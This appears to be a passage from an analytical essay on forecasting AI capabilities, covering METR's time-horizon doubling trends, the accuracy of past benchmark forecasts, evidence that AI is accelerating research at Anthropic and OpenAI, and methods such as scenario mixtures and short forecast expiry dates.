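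*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such errors matter. METR treats each task's human time as known exactly, whereas the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in these times through to the final results. It also tried counting people's failed attempts. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less certain. Counting failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

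Doubling times are more reliable because errors that change all the human times by the same factor cancel out. If one model's horizon is 1 hour and a later model's is 16 hours, there are four doublings between them. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the true horizons are 30 minutes and 8 hours, which are still four doublings apart. But if the 1-hour estimates are right and an expert would need only 4 hours for the 16-hour tasks, there are just two doublings, and progress has been half as fast as it appeared.

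Witkin expects an error of this second kind, because having the right expertise may reduce people's times most on long tasks. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which its public data can't rule out. That would make long tasks look too short and progress look too slow. The two biases have opposite effects, and nobody has measured either well enough to know which is larger. The result of less than 10% is therefore good evidence against random errors in the human times, but not against errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task.

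### Extrapolating from March 2025

In March 2025, the best model had a time horizon of about one hour. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after n months it is

h = 1 hour × 2^(n/d)

November 2026 is 20 months later, which gives these results:

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Doublings | Horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's trend from 2019 to early 2025 | 2.9 | 7 hours |
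| 4.3 months | The reanalysis of data up to GPT-5.2 | 4.7 | 25 hours |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 update | 5.6 | 47 hours |

METR measured up to 27 hours. Going from one hour to 27 in 20 months implies a doubling time of 4.2 months, so the middle row comes closest. But the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks alone has moved METR's estimates before.

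The lower two rows also aren't real forecasts, because their rates draw on models released after March 2025. The 3.6-month rate was fitted last but still misses, because a doubling time gives only the slope of a line through many models, and that line needn't pass through one hour in March 2025. Counting back from 27 hours at 3.6 months per doubling puts the line at about 34 minutes in that month.

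A fairer test uses only what METR had published by March 2025. Besides the seven-month trend, METR had suggested that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024. A four-month doubling time gives a forecast of 32 hours, which is much closer to the 27-hour result than the 7 hours forecast from the seven-month trend. Even if the 27-hour figure were off by up to a factor of 2.3, the true value would be between 12 and 62 hours, so the seven-month forecast would still have been too low.

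### How the starting date changes the forecast

That result seems to favour fitting a trend only to recent models, but later attempts were less clear. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The table starts from the best horizon METR had measured at the time and extends it to 20 November 2026 at these rates and at those from METR's January 2026 revision.

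| Starting point | Period of the fit | Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 (2 h 17 min) | Long run | 210 days | 11 hours |
| | 2024 | 185 days | 13 hours |
| | 2025 | 135 days | 26 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 (5 h 20 min) | Since 2019 | 196 days | 19 hours |
| | Since 2023 | 131 days | 36 hours |
| | Since 2024 | 89 days | 89 hours |

The most recent period gave the best forecast from GPT-5 but by far the worst from Opus 4.5, where the forecast was more than three times the measured 27 hours. The other two forecasts from Opus 4.5 were about equally close. A short period reflects a change in trend sooner, but it contains few models, so one unusually strong or weak release can change the slope a lot.

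Estimating a trend from just two releases can mislead even more. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, recorded horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which came out less than four months later. Those figures give a doubling time of about 6.5 months, and one reader saw GPT-5's results as strong evidence against forecasts of accelerating growth. On METR's revised tasks, the doubling time between the same two models is about 4.5 months.

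One strong release can have the opposite effect. In January 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best time horizon at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she went higher because progress might have sped up. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra called her forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). METR's November estimate of 27 hours is close to her original median, though it comes from different tasks.

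The same choice affects forecasts made now. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, the horizon reaches a working month (167 hours) in June 2028 if it doubles every seven months, and in September 2027 if it doubles every 3.6 months. It reaches a working year (2,000 hours) in July 2030 at the slower rate and October 2028 at the faster one. If the 27-hour figure is wrong by a factor of 2.3, these dates move by about eight months at the slower rate and four at the faster one. The choice of rate has a much larger effect on the working-year date, moving it by 21 months.

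## How have past forecasts fared, and how can forecasters allow for the next change?

Forecasts of AI test scores have been both too high and too low, but the largest errors were underestimates, mostly in mathematics and mostly when a new method arrived. Nobody can reliably predict the next method, but forecasters can work out how much of a prediction depends on methods staying the same and estimate the probability that they will change.

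### Predictions and results

In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict benchmark scores for June 2022. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record on short-range questions). In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues published *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, which predicts agents' scores separately for weak and strong elicitation. *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, describes a fast path to superhuman AI.

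| Forecast | Predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind: MATH, June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Hypermind: MMLU, June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Hypermind: recognising images altered to fool the model, June 2022 | 70.4% | 66.6% |
| FRI tournament: gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2035 (superforecasters), 2030 (experts) | July 2025 |
| Pimpale: SWE-bench Verified, early 2026, weak elicitation | 54% | about 74% |
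| Pimpale: SWE-bench Verified, early 2026, strong elicitation | 87% | about 81% |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, August 2025 | 85% | 75% |
| *AI 2027*: 80% time horizon, end of 2025 | 4 hours | about 1 hour |

The 50.3% on MATH came from Google's Minerva, which had extra training on mathematical text, wrote out its steps and took the most common of many answers. With a single answer it scored 33.6%, so inference compute accounts for about 17 points of the forecast's 38-point error. There was no comparable change in methods for altered images, where progress was slower than forecast.

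In FRI's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. The systems that reached the gold-medal standard were reasoning models, which didn't exist when the forecasts were made.

Pimpale and colleagues fitted a trend to models' ratings in head-to-head comparisons over time, then modelled how benchmark scores rose with those ratings. They warned that this method ignored recent gains from inference compute. The table shows results for Claude Opus 4.5 in the minimal mini-SWE-agent harness and in Anthropic's own set-up. The forecasts for weak and strong elicitation differed by 33 points, but the actual results differed by only about 7. Models had probably learned in training much of what a good harness used to add.

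*AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred. Readers in tdo's discussion thread noticed both misses in August 2025. (The one-hour 80% horizon is estimated from Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 320 minutes, since 80% horizons are usually four to six times shorter.) In the scenario, progress accelerated from the start, but ryan_greenblatt found no very large jumps in 2025 despite much more reinforcement learning. He had thought a 50% horizon of eight hours was possible by that August, but GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes.

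A year later, Greenblatt made the opposite mistake and forecast too low. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, whereas METR's estimate for Anthropic is around 2. Mowshowitz considers a speedup of that size several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which therefore looks too slow on AI's help with research, though it looks too fast on coding tests.

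Forecasts of a slowdown have also been early. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, put growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. The post predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute. METR still reported a doubling every 3.6 months in November 2026, though the prediction also covers 2027.

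### Dates for the broadest milestone

FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports forecasts of when AI will beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. Both dates assume that it happens this century, so the overall median would be later for anyone who doubts that.

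The record on benchmarks is a reason to suspect that these dates are too late, but not a strong one. A system can beat a benchmark by doing well on one set of tasks, while this milestone requires success in every occupation, including those with little training data and no automatic checks. The panel also answered in April and May, before most of the evidence on AI-assisted research in this section came out, and such forecasts can change quickly. In surveys led by Katja Grace, AI researchers gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task by 2060 when asked in 2022, and by 2047 when asked in 2023.

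### Do tests predict what agents do at work?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks from its staff without human intervention. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that serves models.

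Naam argues that such data contradict forecasts based on time horizons. He compares the length of task that agents inside OpenAI and Google complete 80% of the time with METR horizons estimated from the same models' ECI scores. The estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Using the best models available on 1 September, he gets a horizon of 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon, which implies that the internal horizon is about 12 minutes.

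The ratio of 133 is probably too high. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours at 50% success, which suggests horizons of about 4.5 to 7 hours at 80% success. The ratio of 33 is consistent with that range.

Choosing 80% also widens the gap. The first two rows of the next table are OpenAI's estimates. The other two come from fitting METR's curve to those estimates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths in the two groups. The calculation is rough because two points are too few to test the curve's shape and the 80% figures lie far outside the data.

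| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

At 50% success, METR's longest horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's internal one, well below 33 or 133 times. The internal 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly moved, which fits Naam's finding of slow growth. So agents got much better at attempting long tasks but not much more dependable on short ones. The small gain in dependability matters more to anyone who wants to leave an agent unsupervised.

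The human times may not be comparable either, because METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's estimates are for its own researchers, and newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long, OpenAI's 2.2 hours could correspond to 11 to 40 hours on METR's scale, which includes METR's 27 hours. At 80% success, the same adjustment turns 12 minutes into 1 to 3.6 hours, so some of that gap would remain.

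Naam's critics have raised three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies he studied, and some tasks at work are impossible. The third could matter a lot, because if 15% of OpenAI's October tasks were impossible for any agent, the fitted 80% horizon on the rest would be 34 minutes instead of 16. The second has some support too. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reported 76% success on its hardest and least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 points in six months. But the companies define tasks and success differently, so this doesn't show how far ahead Anthropic is.

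The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that OpenAI's mix of tasks changed during the period. Researchers may have learned which tasks to delegate, which would exaggerate the agents' progress, and may also have started delegating harder ones, which would hide some of it.

Naam is therefore right that a time horizon isn't the length of job an agent can be trusted with. But his ratios combine real differences in reliability with differences in whose time is measured and which tasks count, so they don't show that METR's trend is wrong by a factor of 33.

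In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a growing gap between tasks whose results can be verified and open-ended ones.

OpenAI's data partly support them. Agents' running time rose elevenfold, to 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, noticed in the same report that the number of experiments per researcher has nearly levelled out, so more agent work evidently doesn't increase research proportionally. Organisations can still change fast when they want to. By Anthropic's measure, which partly relies on Claude's own ratings, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in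 August, up from under 1% in February. A hospital or a court will probably take much longer to change than an AI company, so a forecast of AI's effects needs a separate estimate of the delay for each kind of organisation.

### Could turnover itself speed up?

If AI does more of the research, new methods might replace old ones more often. The main public evidence is METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up in how fast Anthropic improves its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause it.

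AI could speed up progress without speeding up turnover in methods, by helping to tune existing methods rather than invent new ones. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would help to separate the two effects, but Anthropic redacted them, along with details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Its stated reason, quoted by METR, is that the information could accelerate other developers. METR says that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Interviewees at OpenAI credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

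Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but hasn't seen the unredacted report. Her argument has three steps:

1. Progress comes from growth in training compute and from better methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast to double the total, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty, she uses 2 to 3.
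2. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive.
3. Easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so sustaining the pace takes still more, maybe 10 times.

This is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic's staff report informally, but that agreement is weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff and found that the answers provided little evidence about risk, partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research considered even a fourfold speed-up very unlikely for the AI Anthropic had at the time. The result is also sensitive to the first number: if the true acceleration is 1.4 times, the first two steps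 give a labour speed-up of only about threefold.

In Cotra's third step, progress returns to its old rate unless AI's help keeps growing. This counts against the naive extrapolation she describes, in which each speed-up produces the next and leads to superintelligence within a year.

Other explanations of faster progress give AI's own contribution a smaller role. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the data fit a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos model followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. Three years at that slope would bring as much progress as 4.9 years at the old rate, compared with 5.7 years if the slope is 1.9 times the earlier one, as METR estimates. At OpenAI, pretraining loss began to improve faster in about March 2026, which gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes mostly to people. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale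 up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Applying a backlog like that produces a steep rise that can't continue for long.

Outsiders would probably recognise a real acceleration late. Mowshowitz notes that a single jump could explain the results from Anthropic's public models alone, and that adding unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Company statements can also lag behind private estimates. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI wasn't yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. METR calculated from the private version of the same document that one leading indicator implied 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed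 the company's early warning threshold by mid-July.

The evidence for faster progress at Anthropic is therefore fairly good, but the evidence for more frequent changes of method is weak. A careful forecaster would still allow for such changes coming sooner than they did between 2020 and 2024.

### Separate forecasts for the model, harness and budget

Forecasters can prepare for a change by forecasting the parts of a system separately. A forecaster might expect next year's weights to multiply the time horizon by 4, a better harness by 1.3 and a larger token budget by 1.5, for a combined factor of 7.8. When the new model arrives, testers can run it in the old harness with the old budget and find out which part of the forecast was wrong.

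Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts for weak and strong elicitation show why this helps. One was 20 points too low and the other 6 points too high, but their average, 70.5%, was only about 7 points below the average result of about 77.5%.

The weakness is that the parts interact. If the new model has learned in training what the harness used to supply, the factor of 1.3 disappears and the total is 6. The old harness may also work badly with the new model, as METR found with o1-preview. Few testers publish the paired runs needed to measure these effects.

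### A mixture of scenarios

A mixture forecast can allow for a change in trend, which a single trend line can't. It gives each scenario a probability and adds up the weighted results. This example starts from METR's 27 hours in November 2026 and looks one year ahead. It assumes that any break in the trend happens immediately, and that the result within each scenario has a standard deviation of one doubling. The last two columns give the chance of reaching a working month (167 hours) and a working year (2,000 hours).

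| Scenario | Probability | Doubling time | Central horizon | Month | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 60% | 3.6 months | 272 hours | 76% | 0.2% |
| Progress slows | 25% | 7 months | 89 hours | 18% | under 0.01% |
| Progress speeds up | 15% | 2.4 months | 864 hours | 99% | 11% |
| Mixture | 100% | | | 65% | 1.8% |

For tasks that take a working month, the calculation is 0.60 × 76% + 0.25 × 18% + 0.15 × 99% = 65%. Allowing for breaks in the trend lowers the chance of month-long tasks by 11 points, but makes year-long tasks about nine times as likely as the trend alone suggests. Someone preparing for a dangerous capability would want to know the chance of year-long tasks, which a single trend line greatly understates.

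The probabilities of the scenarios are guesses. METR's data since 2019 contain one fairly clear break and perhaps a second, but one or two breaks are little basis for the implied rate of roughly 13% to 26% a year. The example assumes a higher chance of change for specific reasons. Reinforcement learning compute can't keep growing as fast as it did, and AI may be speeding up research. Developers could also slow down on purpose, as Anthropic's chief executive urged the industry to do in September (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Swapping the probabilities of the slower and faster scenarios raises the chance of month-long tasks to 73% and of year-long tasks to 2.9%. Forecasters should therefore publish the probabilities with the result, so that others can substitute their own.

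### Tests on a later generation

A forecaster can also fit a method to one generation of models and test it on the next, as Epoch AI did when it looked for trend breaks. Testing on randomly held-out models from the same generation is much easier, because they share a training recipe with the models used to fit the method.

Errors from such tests show how wide a forecast's range should be. METR's seven-month trend was off by a factor of almost four after 20 months, so a 20-month forecast made the same way today should allow for an error at least that large in either direction.

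But there have been only a few generations, and forecasters already know how they turned out, so it is easy to choose a method that fits them by chance. Testing a method on past changes also gives little evidence of how it will handle a new kind of change. Pimpale and colleagues tested six methods on 38 existing models before choosing one, and still failed to predict how much models would improve in a simple harness.

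### Outcomes instead of test scores

Forecasts of outcomes such as revenue or completed work avoid some of these problems, because these measures remain informative after a benchmark saturates. According to *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026.

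Outcomes can also mislead. Over that period OpenAI grew 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the total rose, even if neither company's own growth rate changed. Measures of output can be inflated too. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

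An outcome also needs a precise definition. In autumn 2025, OpenAI set itself the goal of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026. *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier OpenAI report in the same series, said the company had met this goal, defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, OpenAI's agents finished 35% of tasks of four to eight hours unaided. Both statements can be true, because the definition sets no minimum success rate and allows human direction. A forecast that agents will complete at least half of a fixed sample of day-long tasks without help by a set date would leave much less room for dispute.

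### Short expiry dates

Finally, forecasters can give each forecast an expiry date, after which nobody should use it without updating it. Starting from the same horizon, doubling times of 3.6 and 7 months give forecasts that differ by a factor of less than 2 after six months and about 9 after two years. Six months is therefore a reasonable default at the current pace. A forecast should expire sooner if a new type of training appears or the test is revised. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to the end of February, already describes the task suite released that January as nearly saturated.

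Forecasters who update often can read too much into a single release, as happened with GPT-5. Forecasts with short expiry dates also don't suit decisions that take years to carry out. A government planning a power station or a new degree course needs a view of the 2030s, and updating that view every six months won't make it accurate. The government can, however, split the commitment into stages and check the forecast again before paying for each one.
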